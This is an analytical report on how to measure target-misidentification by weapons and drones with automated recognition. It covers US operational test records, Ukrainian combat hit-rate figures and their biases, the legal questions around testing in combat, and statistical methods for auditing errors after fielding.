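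In the operational test, 45 of the 59 drops succeeded, nine failed, and DOT&E excluded the other five. DOT&E traced three of the failures to the seeker or its algorithms. The other six came from a faulty gyroscope, a damaged dome over the seeker, two electrical faults and two problems with encryption software. The bomb used its seeker to find the target in 43 of the drops. Even if all three seeker or algorithm failures had involved choosing the wrong vehicle, the misidentification rate would be about 7 percent (95 percent interval roughly 1 to 19 percent).

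The bomb's performance depended heavily on prior information about the target's location. DOT&E found that it performed well against moving targets when it received valid targeting data, but the controllers who direct air strikes for ground troops sometimes sent incorrect data because they were unfamiliar with the different datalink kits in the test. During the first operational drops, wrong encryption keys on one mission and corrupted updates on another left the target outside the seeker's view.

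Crews could also define exclusion zones, which the bomb is not supposed to attack and which could protect a school or a busy market even if the seeker could not recognise it. But planning took more than 50 minutes per bomb, against a limit of five. This was partly because exclusion zones were hard to create, so a crew in a hurry might leave them out.

The Air Force's Air Combat Command approved the bomb for the F-15E in September 2020, and DOT&E judged it operationally effective on that aircraft. The Navy's first four missions with the bomb on the F/A-18, in fiscal 2021, all failed. Three failed because of configuration errors, datalink entry failures and aircraft software, and the fourth failure was still under investigation. In two operational tests in fiscal 2024, the bomb performed as expected against one stationary and one moving target.

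### Five weapons compared

The table counts a failure as linked to recognition if the source attributes it to the seeker or the seeker's algorithms, or reports that the weapon failed to acquire a target.

| Weapon | How it finds a target | Results | Failures linked to recognition | Decoys or civilian objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon, to 1991 | Heat | 44 of 49 tests successful | None named | Countermeasures in 10 tests |
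| SADARM, 1994–98 | Radar and heat | 19 hits from 44 submunitions in two early tests; too few kills in the operational test | Not separated from other causes | Nets, foliage and earth banks; other military vehicles |
| BAT, to 2000 | Sound, then heat | 6 of 14 flights successful; later 7 hits from 13 submunitions | 3 of 8 unsuccessful flights | None mentioned |
| Non-Line-of-Sight missile, 2008–10 | Infrared seeker, laser or coordinates | 8 of 13 flights successful; later 2 hits from 6 shots | Unclear; missiles using the seeker missed 6 of 11 times | Countermeasures in two flights |
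| Small Diameter Bomb II, to 2019 | Radar and infrared seeker, laser or coordinates | 25 of 31 confidence drops and 45 of 54 scored operational drops successful | 3 of 9 operational failures | Decoys and confusers, number not given |

The two weapons that did best had easier recognition tasks. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon treated almost any hot engine in the area as a target. The Small Diameter Bomb II was given the target's reported position and, as far as the public reports show, only had to distinguish wheeled vehicles from tracked ones. That distinction could stop a bomb meant for a tank from hitting a bus, but not one meant for a mobile missile launcher, which also has wheels.

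The weapons also attacked different numbers of vehicles, and their testers defined success differently, so ranking them by success rate would be misleading. A success could mean several tanks knocked out for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, but for the Small Diameter Bomb II it means that one bomb worked.

Mechanical faults are common in other weapons too. In fiscal 2004, DOT&E assessed 14 systems in detail and judged two not operationally effective and seven not operationally suitable. Suitability includes reliability. Mechanical faults make recognition harder to test, because a submunition whose parachute fails uses up one of the few shots the programme can afford without providing any evidence about its sensors. A developer can learn more about recognition by flying the seeker on an aircraft over many vehicles, as the Small Diameter Bomb II programme did.

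### Attacks on non-targets

None of these reports gives the rate at which the weapon attacked non-targets, probably mainly because the Pentagon bought the weapons to destroy armoured columns and wrote their requirements in terms of kills and reliability. A programme could meet those requirements without anyone counting the non-targets its weapon would have hit.

The small sample sizes would have been a problem even if someone had counted misidentifications. If all 31 confidence drops of the Small Diameter Bomb II had taken place next to a decoy and no bomb had attacked one, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the rate of attacks on decoys would still be about 9 percent. That bound would apply only to the kinds of decoy on the range, not to buses or ambulances.

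None of these tests was set up to measure how often a weapon attacks non-targets, a rate that would include errors like Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. The one published strike on a secondary target, in 19 guided flights, gives a rate of 5 percent, with an interval from about 0.1 to 26 percent. That rate does not measure attacks on non-targets, because a secondary target is still a target.

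Classified reports may contain better figures. In 2011 Ratches, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote that the reliability of target recognition was generally unacceptable in "all but a few situations". He added that this was difficult to substantiate without referring to classified literature. Outsiders can take this as the judgement of someone who had access to that literature, but they can't check it or find out which situations he meant. His assessment also predates modern neural networks.

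### The removal of DOT&E's reports

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website to a network that requires a military access card. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times.

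The concern has some basis, because an enemy could learn from the Small Diameter Bomb II reports that the bomb once had trouble with stationary targets and depended heavily on its datalink. But DOT&E could already protect the most sensitive results by putting them in classified reports or annexes. Foreign intelligence services have also had years to save the public reports, so the concern is stronger for future reports than for old ones.

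Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bloomberg that a 2011 law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the removal "a dangerous reversal". She and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August and asked for answers by the 26th, according to Military Times. Officials had also briefly taken the reports offline after the 11 September 2001 attacks, but still gave news organisations paper copies.

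Much of the older record is available elsewhere. GlobalSecurity, a private website, has copies of DOT&E's reports on SADARM, BAT and the Non-Line-of-Sight missile, and GAO publishes its own audits. DOT&E's *FY 2018 Annual Report* (2018), which contains the confidence tests of the Small Diameter Bomb II, has been posted on DocumentCloud, a document-sharing site, and CSIS has hosted a copy of DOT&E's report for fiscal 2020. These copies of DOT&E's reports exist because somebody happened to save them, so a less prominent programme may have none.

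GAO's audits can't fully replace the missing reports. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, but it concentrates on schedules, costs and development practices rather than individual test shots. Earlier in 2026, officials also blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35.

Even before the removal, the public record was a biased sample of test results. Auditors and journalists pay more attention to programmes in trouble, which makes failures easier to find, while companies prefer to advertise their successes. For instance, Microwave Journal carried an account of a BAT test in which the missile "performed perfectly" and its three live submunitions destroyed three vehicles in a field of 20. Three submunitions with the hit rate of the 2000 test, seven out of 13, would all hit about one time in six. If a company ran six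 such tests and publicised only the best one, readers could easily think a mediocre weapon was perfect.

DOT&E's annual reports reduced this bias because the office had to report on the programmes it oversaw regardless of how their tests went. It published its fiscal 2025 report in March 2026, four months before the restriction. If the policy stays in place, outsiders will have to judge the next generation of target-recognising weapons mostly from company announcements, leaks and whatever GAO is allowed to publish.

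## Combat in Ukraine as a source of test evidence

Ukraine's drones hit more than 181,000 targets in May 2026, or almost 6,000 a day, according to the defence minister's figures in *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones* (2026). The five American weapons made a few hundred shots in total in their published tests. The war offers far more trials than a test range does, and against a real enemy. But almost all the published figures count hits, which don't show whether the drone identified its target correctly or, for example, hit a family's van instead of a tank.

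### Steering through the last few hundred metres

Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, explains why pilots often fail near the end of the flight. Russian units jam radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, and hills or buildings can block the link. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, enough time for a truck at 50 kilometres per hour to travel about 28 to 42 metres.

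Terminal guidance software flies the drone over this last stretch. With a $50 to $100 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame, another steers the drone, and a neural network keeps adjusting the truck's outline. The drone continues its attack even if jamming cuts its link to the pilot.

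Following an object is much easier than identifying it. A basic tracker only has to find the patch of each new frame that best matches the patch the pilot marked, without classifying the object as a truck, tank or ambulance. In most of these attacks the pilot makes the identification, often from low-resolution analogue video. A pilot who realises a second later that what looked like a truck is an ambulance can't call off the attack if the link has been lost.

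Some modules also recognise objects. ZIR, another Ukrainian product, detects targets automatically from a kilometre away. CSIS lists civilian cars and minivans, alongside tanks and infantry, among the objects ZIR can identify, but does not explain whether the software nominates the civilian vehicles as targets or ignores them.

### Drones said to choose their own targets

CSIS found in 2025 that drones in Ukraine typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now works for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider in 2026 that all deployed systems still had a human in the loop to a large extent, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

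*Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist about an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones reportedly lost contact with their operators on entering an area, then searched for targets and attacked them on their own. The evidence was destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers found there afterwards. Because many weapons are firing on a front line, such remains cannot show which drone hit what, or what else it might have attacked.

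Ukrainian investigators similarly claimed that a Russian drone chose its own target and killed three people. They found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). The software is good evidence of what the drone could do, but a person could still have marked the target in this attack. The head of a Russian drone company told state media that the Hornet, an American-made drone used by Ukraine, relies on its software to choose targets. He warned that it could hit a bus full of children but offered no evidence that it had (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). Zhluktenko, however, says the Hornet locks onto a target after an operator chooses it. None of these claims of independent target selection appears to have outside confirmation.

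In a middle case, an operator sends a drone to an area, and if the link fails, the drone's software searches there and chooses the target. One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks this is feasible but warns that an error on a long flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

### Success rates and who reported them

CSIS's best-known figures are success rates of about 10 to 20 percent for drones under manual control and 70 to 80 percent for drones with automated guidance. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and companies, several of whom agreed on them, and CSIS does not cite flight logs. CSIS calls the improvement three- to fourfold, although the ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. Highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent under manual control, so the gain is smaller when the software replaces one of them.

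In these figures, a strike counts as a success if the drone lands within a "reasonable impact radius". The drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily a weak point, so a strike can count as a success without destroying anything.

Newer figures cover the HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing. It scored five hits in 14 attempts, according to a Ukrainian document cited in Militarnyi's *WELT*. POLITICO found the same count in German defence ministry information, in a report that the research centre ECCI reposted as *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). Both accounts attribute most of the failures to technical faults, such as unstable video, rather than to Russian defences.

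The same drone, Helsing's HX-2, did far better on ranges. UNITED24 Media mentions reports of 17 hits in 17 launches at Munster in Germany, and razomua.media reports that the drone struck 15 of 17 targets in a 2026 exercise in Lithuania.

| Drone | Setting | Hits | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual drones | Combat | 10–20% | Interviews |
| Drones with automated guidance | Combat | 70–80% | Interviews |
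| HX-2 | Combat | 5 of 14 (36%) | Ukrainian document |
| HX-2 | Munster range | 17 of 17 (100%) | Leaked results |
| HX-2 | Exercise in Lithuania | 15 of 17 (88%) | Press report |

Helsing objects that so few combat flights cannot support a reliable rate. The objection is fair about the rate itself, because the 95 percent interval around five hits in 14 attempts is about 13 to 65 percent. But chance is a poor explanation for the gap between results on the range and in combat. If the HX-2 hit 80 percent of the time in combat, 14 independent attempts would produce at most five hits less than once in 2,000 series.

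Some HX-2s in Ukraine lacked promised functions, which were to include terminal guidance, according to an internal German presentation described in UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*. The combat figure may therefore be weak evidence about the software Helsing is selling. Helsing rejected many of the reported findings, and a German defence ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation, Kyiv Post reports.

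### Hits on the wrong vehicle

None of these rates measures whether targets were identified correctly. If pilots mark 100 vehicles and the drones hit 80, the hit rate is 80 percent even if all 80 were civilian cars.

Marking civilian vehicles as targets can raise a unit's hit rate, because civilian vehicles rarely carry jammers. Suppose a drone hits 75 percent of the military vehicles it is sent against and 95 percent of the civilian ones. A careful unit that marks 100 military vehicles gets 75 hits. A careless unit that marks 80 military and 20 civilian vehicles gets 60 plus 19, or 79 hits, so it has the better record even though almost a quarter of its hits were on civilian vehicles.

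To calculate an identification rate, someone has to establish what each marked vehicle was, including the ones the drones missed.

### The case for testing in combat

Combat exposes faults that range-test planners do not anticipate. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies and struggled in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times and used what they learned in a new model that resists jamming. Ukrainian jammers also frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces. Range tests would probably leave out this problem.

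The enemy also supplies real decoys and camouflage, so testers don't have to devise them. At May's pace, Ukraine's drones made 299 hits in little more than an hour, and 299 trials without an error would show an error rate below 1 percent. But nobody has published what share of the hits struck the right kind of object.

Developers can correct faults quickly too. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week of recordings to learn a new type, and its developers then update every station remotely. CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, one of the few such figures from the war, but does not specify whether this is the share of alarms that were false or the share of harmless sounds that set off an alarm.

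Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody cares more about weapons working than the soldiers whose lives depend on them. This is a good reason to expect crews to report drones that crash, but a weaker reason to expect them to report drones that hit the wrong car, because that failure does not endanger the crew.

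### Brave1 and its test programme

Brave1 is the Ukrainian government's organisation for developing and buying defence technology. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine invites foreign defense companies to test weapons on the battlefield* reported that in July 2025 Brave1 opened the front line to foreign firms through a programme called Test in Ukraine. A company sends its product and trains users online, and Ukrainian forces test it and send back reports, according to FBC News' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025), a Reuters story. dev.ua adds that the programme also offers a test range with conditions close to combat. Komersant Ukrainian's *New technologies against Russia* (2025) notes that Brave1 did not disclose which companies had signed up, so outsiders can't check what became of their products.

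In September 2026 Brave1 and the defence ministry published the results of a range trial of terminal guidance from seven companies. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six teams passed and were recommended for procurement.

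Testing every product in the same scenario with the same pass mark is better than comparing companies' brochures, but three attempts are too few to show much about any one product. A module that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 80 percent of the time would fail about one trial in ten. The published accounts also mention no decoys or civilian vehicles. If the armoured vehicle was the only moving object there, a module that attacked the nearest moving object would have passed.

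LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) quotes the ministry's assurance that a human decides on the use of force. It also reports that more than 70 AI-based systems are in service, so buyers need a way to tell the good ones from the bad.

### What the combat record leaves out

The Ukrainian government counted more than 800,000 verified drone hits in roughly the first five months of 2026 but did not publish the number of launches, so its total does not give a hit rate. The ministry also says that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold during the year, but if launches of guided drones rose twentyfold, the hit rate halved. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that drones account for over 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), which is a share of all strikes and not a success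 rate. Units could fix this gap by logging every drone before take-off, including those that never leave the ground. One report on the HX-2 claims that only a quarter of the drones in a Ukrainian trial took off, which a rate per completed flight would not show.

Drones that lose their link send back no video of the result. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, 60 send video to the end, and 48 of those hit. The unit might claim a hit rate of 80 percent, but the true rate could be from 48 to 88 percent, depending on how many of the other 40 hit. The missing results affect assessments of terminal guidance most, because the software matters most after the link has failed. Units should therefore record "unknown" as an outcome and send a second drone to film a sample of attacks. The control station can also save the picture when the pilot marks the target, while the link still works. Reviewers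 could then check the pilot's choice even if nobody saw the impact.

Units tend to keep videos of their successes. If a unit hits half its targets but keeps 90 percent of its videos of hits and 20 percent of its videos of misses, the hit rate in its archive will be 82 percent. Ukrainian crews also have a strong motive to document hits, because each confirmed hit earns them points that they can exchange for drones and other equipment. A unit has even less reason to save a video of a strike on a civilian car than a video of a miss. Storing all video automatically would help, provided someone outside the unit examines a random sample.

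Many of the figures come from people with a commercial interest in the results. Helsing called the documented hit rate of the HX-2's first flights in Ukraine "encouraging" without giving a number, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). Leaked documents are not a neutral sample either, because the leaker chooses which ones to release. A buyer can reduce both problems by defining success in advance, keeping the raw logs itself and recording the software version on each drone.

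The lack of civilians near the front is harder to correct for. A drone that attacks anything with wheels may do little visible harm where nearly all traffic is military, and its record will look excellent. The same software could endanger civilians on supply roads far behind the line, where Ukrainian units increasingly rely on AI to attack Russian logistics, according to UNN. Testers can't measure that risk from attack logs alone, so they would still need unarmed flights over roads with ordinary traffic.

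Finally, combat figures go out of date. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reported in June 2026 that a leading Ukrainian long-range drone might be recovering after a long, steep loss of effectiveness. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate during 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026). Both examples concern reaching the target, but new camouflage could change recognition just as fast. If a drone hits 80 percent of the time for ten weeks and a new jammer then cuts that to 40 percent, the cumulative rate two weeks later is still 73 percent, assuming a steady number of launches. Dated records for each software version would show the drop, although a week's data from one unit may be too little to measure it precisely.

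### Consent and the law

Unlike participants in a medical trial, civilians near a front line can't refuse to be exposed to a weapons test, and they probably won't know that one is taking place. Soldiers may also have little choice. A foreign company may gain a selling point from testing its product in Ukraine, while any failures injure Ukrainians or civilians under Russian occupation.

Published objections to Brave1's programme are scarce. The OECD's *Ukraine Launches Platform for Foreign AI-Enabled Weapons Testing in Active War Zone* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to "significant risks". However, the text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

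The law of war has no exemption for experiments, so an attacker testing a new weapon in combat must still direct force at military targets and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Horowitz stresses that humans remain responsible for the use of force with any weapon, including an autonomous one. But a commander can't judge the risk to civilians from a weapon whose errors nobody has measured. CSIS adds that Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes it harder to write rules for testing one.

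Testers can learn from an unarmed flight whether software can tell a bus from a troop carrier, so the need for new weapons in Ukraine does not justify using the front line to find out. Defenders of combat testing can reply that Ukraine did not choose the war and that people also die when new weapons are refused. The alternative to an unproven guidance module may be a manual drone with a three-second delay, or an artillery shell. This is a good argument for trying a module that has already passed range tests with civilian objects, in an area where few civilians remain.

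### The Pentagon's evidence rule

Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, gives combat evidence a formal role in American buying decisions. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote to industry in October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," according to MeriTalk. Hegseth had already called for choosing technologies through realistic exercises and, where possible, use in combat, with Ukraine as an example, according to Portal Obronny's *Pentagon utworzył dowództwo wojny autonomicznej. JAWC ma wdrażać AI i drony*.

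The rule is better than buying drones based on demonstrations, and it could stop money going to ones that work only on test ranges. The letter also promises care, saying that "Urgency does not excuse imprecision," in the text quoted by The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

However, the published excerpts do not define combat performance. If it means confirmed hits per launch, the Pentagon would rate the careless unit's 79 percent above the careful unit's 75 and might credit the drone for the difference. To avoid this, it would have to count strikes on the wrong objects as failures and pay for the work of finding those strikes. According to the letter, commanders in the Pacific and Europe may need different mixes of systems. By the same reasoning, a drone's record in one theatre is weak evidence of how it would perform in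 the traffic of another.

There may be little time to settle these questions. National Law Review reports that Army guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of autonomous fires and combat vehicles by fiscal 2028. MeriTalk notes that the letter to industry gives no start date for operational testing.

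## Measuring errors after a weapon is fielded

An error rate measured before fielding can become outdated even if the software doesn't change. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) uses the term "model drift" for a loss of reliability over time. A weapon's network usually stays the same between updates, but the objects it encounters and the images it receives change.

A weapon can become less accurate after it is fielded because the enemy adopts new camouflage, sand scratches the window of a thermal camera, or a technician fits a replacement camera that produces slightly different images. Its nominations can also become less reliable as the army destroys targets, because real targets then make up a smaller share of the vehicles present. If the example town started with 50 targets instead of 5 alongside its 2,000 civilian vehicles, about 70 percent of the software's nominations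 would be right. Once the army had destroyed 45 of the targets, the figure would be 19 percent.

### What to record

To calculate error rates in service, an army needs a record of every nomination, whether or not anyone attacked the object.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Nomination | Image, time, position, class, score and threshold |
| Conditions | Software version, sensor, distance, angle and weather |
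| Decision | Approved or rejected, time taken, and other information the operator had |
| Result | Hit, missed, called off or unknown |
| Identity | Target, non-target or unknown, with the evidence and the name of whoever judged it |
| Other objects | Number examined but not nominated, and a random sample of their images |

Suppose the software nominates 1,000 vehicles as targets in a month, and operators approve 200 of them. Reviewers establish the identity of 100 approved and 100 rejected vehicles, chosen at random, and find that 10 of the approved ones and 80 of the rejected ones were not targets. At those rates, about 20 of the 200 approved vehicles and 640 of the 800 rejected ones were false nominations, so the software's precision was about 34 percent. An army that checked only the vehicles it struck would have estimated 90 percent.

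Missed targets are harder to count. If reviewers checked 1,000 of the 99,000 vehicles that the software ignored and found no targets, the software could still have missed about 300 targets, by the rule of three. It correctly nominated about 340, so its detection rate could be as low as 53 percent.

### Strike assessments as ground truth

After an attack, analysts usually study video or satellite images to judge what the weapon hit. A burnt-out chassis may show that the weapon hit a lorry, but not whose lorry it was. A large second explosion suggests ammunition, although a civilian fuel tanker can also explode.

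The analysts who assess a strike often belong to the force that made it and know that the force believed the target was military, so they may miss its mistakes. If 50 of 500 strikes hit the wrong object and the analysts recognise only 15 of those mistakes, they will report an error rate of 3 percent instead of 10.

Official findings can also take years to become public. In 2015 Dutch air strikes on a car-bomb factory in Iraq set off a munitions depot and killed at least 70 civilians. The public did not learn of Dutch responsibility until 2019, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*. The factory was the intended target, so this was not a misidentification, but an error rate published after a similar delay would be useless for correcting a weapon during a war.

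Rejected nominations are easier to check in one respect, because the vehicle still exists. A drone can follow a sample of rejected lorries and see where they go. Armies have less reason to do this than to assess strikes, because a lorry that nobody attacked will not appear in a list of destroyed targets or a complaint about civilian deaths.

### 500 strikes and 100 investigations

Suppose an army has made 500 strikes and investigated 100, and 10 of those hit the wrong object. If the other 400 strikes were all correct, the misidentification rate is 10 out of 500, or 2 percent. If they were all wrong, it is 410 out of 500, or 82 percent. In general, with N strikes, n investigations and m misidentifications found, the true share lies between

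m/N and (m + N − n)/N.

The gap between the two limits is the share of strikes that nobody investigated, here 80 percentage points. To narrow it to 10 points, the army would have to investigate 450 strikes.

Random selection helps far more. If the army chose the 100 strikes at random and determined whether each target was correctly identified, the estimated misidentification rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 18 percent.

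Armies seldom choose that way. If they investigate strikes that prompted reports of civilian deaths, the other 400 probably contain a smaller share of errors. If they investigate the strikes with the clearest video, the others may contain a larger share, because the software and the operator may also have had a poor view. Without knowing how the army chose which strikes to investigate, a reader can't tell whether 10 percent is too high or too low.

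### A random audit

An audit office outside the unit starts with the complete list of engagements, including misses and lost weapons. A computer randomly selects engagements for review, preferably soon after each attack, before evidence disappears and before anyone knows whether the case will be embarrassing. The office then collects evidence that was not used to nominate the target, such as earlier surveillance, ownership records, witness accounts or film from another aircraft. At least two reviewers identify the object without seeing the software's label and record it as a target, a non-target or unknown.

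The unknown cases need to stay in the calculation. If reviewers identify 70 of 100 sampled objects and find that 7 were not targets, the error rate in the sample lies between 7 and 37 percent. If the office audited 400 strikes and 30 percent of the objects were still unknown, the gap between the limits would still be 30 points. The office would do better to spend the money investigating the first 100 further.

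As in tests before fielding, the office can sample some groups more heavily, such as strikes on flatbed lorries, and weight the results afterwards.

### A running test

An audit estimates the average error rate over a period, and that average may hide a recent increase. Analysts can check for such an increase as results arrive by using the cumulative sum, a method that the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

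Suppose tests before fielding found that 5 percent of engagements hit the wrong object, and the army wants a warning if the rate rises to 15 percent. A wrong engagement is three times as likely at the higher rate (0.15/0.05), and a correct one is about 0.89 times as likely (0.85/0.95). The logarithms of these ratios are 1.10 and −0.11, so an error counts about ten times as much as a correct engagement and in the opposite direction. The army can therefore keep score as follows:

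1. Start at zero.
2. Add 10 points for each misidentification.
3. Subtract 1 point for each correct engagement, but never go below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 30.

If the first engagement is wrong, the score is 10. Four correct ones bring it down to 6, and another error raises it to 16. Two more correct engagements and a third error bring it to 24. Three more correct engagements and a fourth error bring it to 31, which sets off the alarm after 13 engagements.

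These are the average numbers of checked engagements before an alarm, if the score starts at zero and the engagements are independent:

| True error rate | Engagements before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% (as tested) | 680 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 15% | 39 |

Any alarm in the first row is a false alarm. Lowering the alarm level to 20 points would reduce the number of engagements needed to detect the 15 percent rate from about 39 to about 24, but it would produce a false alarm about once every 180 engagements.

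Detection is slow when an army seldom uses a weapon. At 20 strikes a month, with every result known immediately, the test would take about two months on average to detect that the error rate had tripled. If auditors checked only one strike in five, it would take almost ten months, and about 29 strikes would have hit the wrong object by then. Detecting a doubling would take almost two years. Investigations that last for months would add to the delay.

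An army can get an earlier hint from figures that need no ground truth, such as nominations per hour, the average score, or the share of nominations that operators reject. If operators normally reject 30 percent of nominations and this week they rejected 60 percent, something has changed. The cause may only be different traffic or new orders to the operators, so the right response is an immediate audit. These figures would not reveal an error that the software and the operators share.

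### Updates and suspensions

A software update changes the system that the army has been measuring. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same stored images of civilian vehicles and compare the results image by image. Suppose each version wrongly nominates 20 of 2,000 vehicles as targets. If 15 of the new version's 20 were not among the old version's, the update has corrected 15 errors and introduced 15 new ones. The new errors may all involve a type of lorry common where the army is fighting.

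The stored images gradually become less like those the weapon collects in service, and developers may learn which ones the test contains. GAO notes that White House guidance on buying AI calls for test data that the supplier cannot see and that resemble the data in use. An army can add new cases by running the new version in the background on live sensor data while operators continue to use the old one. Reviewers can then check the vehicles for which the two versions give different results, which does not require a strike.

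Each version also needs its own running score. If a developer updates the software every month and auditors resolve ten strikes a month, no version will accumulate the 39 results that the test needs, on average, to detect a tripled error rate. A second score that combines all versions would preserve some of that evidence, but several good versions could make a bad one hard to detect.

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires monitoring after fielding, and the ethical principles it includes call for the ability to deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior". The principles don't set a number of errors that requires deactivation. An army could decide in advance to suspend autonomous attacks in populated areas after an alarm at 30 points until investigators find the cause, and to stop attacks on similar buildings immediately after a confirmed strike on a school.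 The rule should name an official outside the unit who can order the suspension, and specify what evidence would end it.

Commanders may object that a false alarm could deprive troops of a weapon they need, which is a strong reason not to switch off an air defence system during a missile attack. The first response could instead be to require confirmation from a second sensor or an operator's approval, at least when there is time.

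### Monitoring at the Pentagon

In GAO's October 2026 survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, three officials said they did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment, KJZZ reports. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The three "don't know" answers do not mean the systems will go unmonitored, especially if the projects are at an early stage.

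The department's wider effort on responsible AI has been slow. Of 64 planned measures, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help the department's components share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time.

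In its April report on AI purchases across the government, GAO found that officials at all five agencies it studied, including the Pentagon, had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. The contract itself can prevent monitoring. For example, the federal disaster agency used an existing contract to save time and then could not require the supplier to test its planning software after the award. Maven's managers told GAO that the Pentagon first funded the programme without well-defined requirements, which made it hard to hold suppliers to account. The managers are now adding performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts.

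Operators may be the first to notice a new kind of error, but they need a way to report it. GAO recommended that the Navy require test plans to include continuing user feedback. The Navy refused, saying existing policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*.

### Tracking civilian harm

Records of civilian harm are the closest thing many armies have to a check on misidentification, but they don't measure how often it happens. A strike on the right building can kill people next door, and a missile that hits an empty civilian lorry by mistake may kill nobody. American strikes in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, a toll that the Pentagon's annual report confirmed, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Two strikes caused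 most of the deaths, but the total does not show how many strikes hit something other than the intended target.

The Pentagon has since lost much of its capacity to find out. ProPublica reports that its civilian-protection staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". It asked to keep 16 posts, said it needed at least nine, and ended up with one. (Other reports say it had ten before the cuts.)

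The Pentagon's central civilian-protection office shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian harm, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The office also developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman, 2026) reports that an April plan would bring civilian-protection staff across the department back up to about 70, but that Hegseth had not approved it by the end of August.

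Bowman's sources also described scores of incidents in Iran that deserved at least an initial review, out of some 17,000 American and Israeli strikes. Even 100 incidents would be about 0.6 percent of the strikes, but that is not an error rate, because many of the reports concern bystanders and a wrong strike may go unreported if nobody survives or the survivors can't reach anyone.

### Evidence from outside investigators

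Groups such as Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian harm, can supply evidence that the attacker did not produce. Relatives and neighbours may know who owned a lorry and what it was carrying, which aerial images cannot show. Outside investigators can also make mistakes, and witnesses may hide a fighter's role or be afraid to mention it.

Suppose outside investigators identify 15 misidentifications among the 500 strikes in the earlier example. Five are among the ten that the army found, and the other ten are among the strikes it never investigated. At least 20 strikes were then wrong, which raises the lower limit from 2 to 4 percent. The upper limit stays at 82 percent because the outside investigators have not shown that any of the other strikes were correct.

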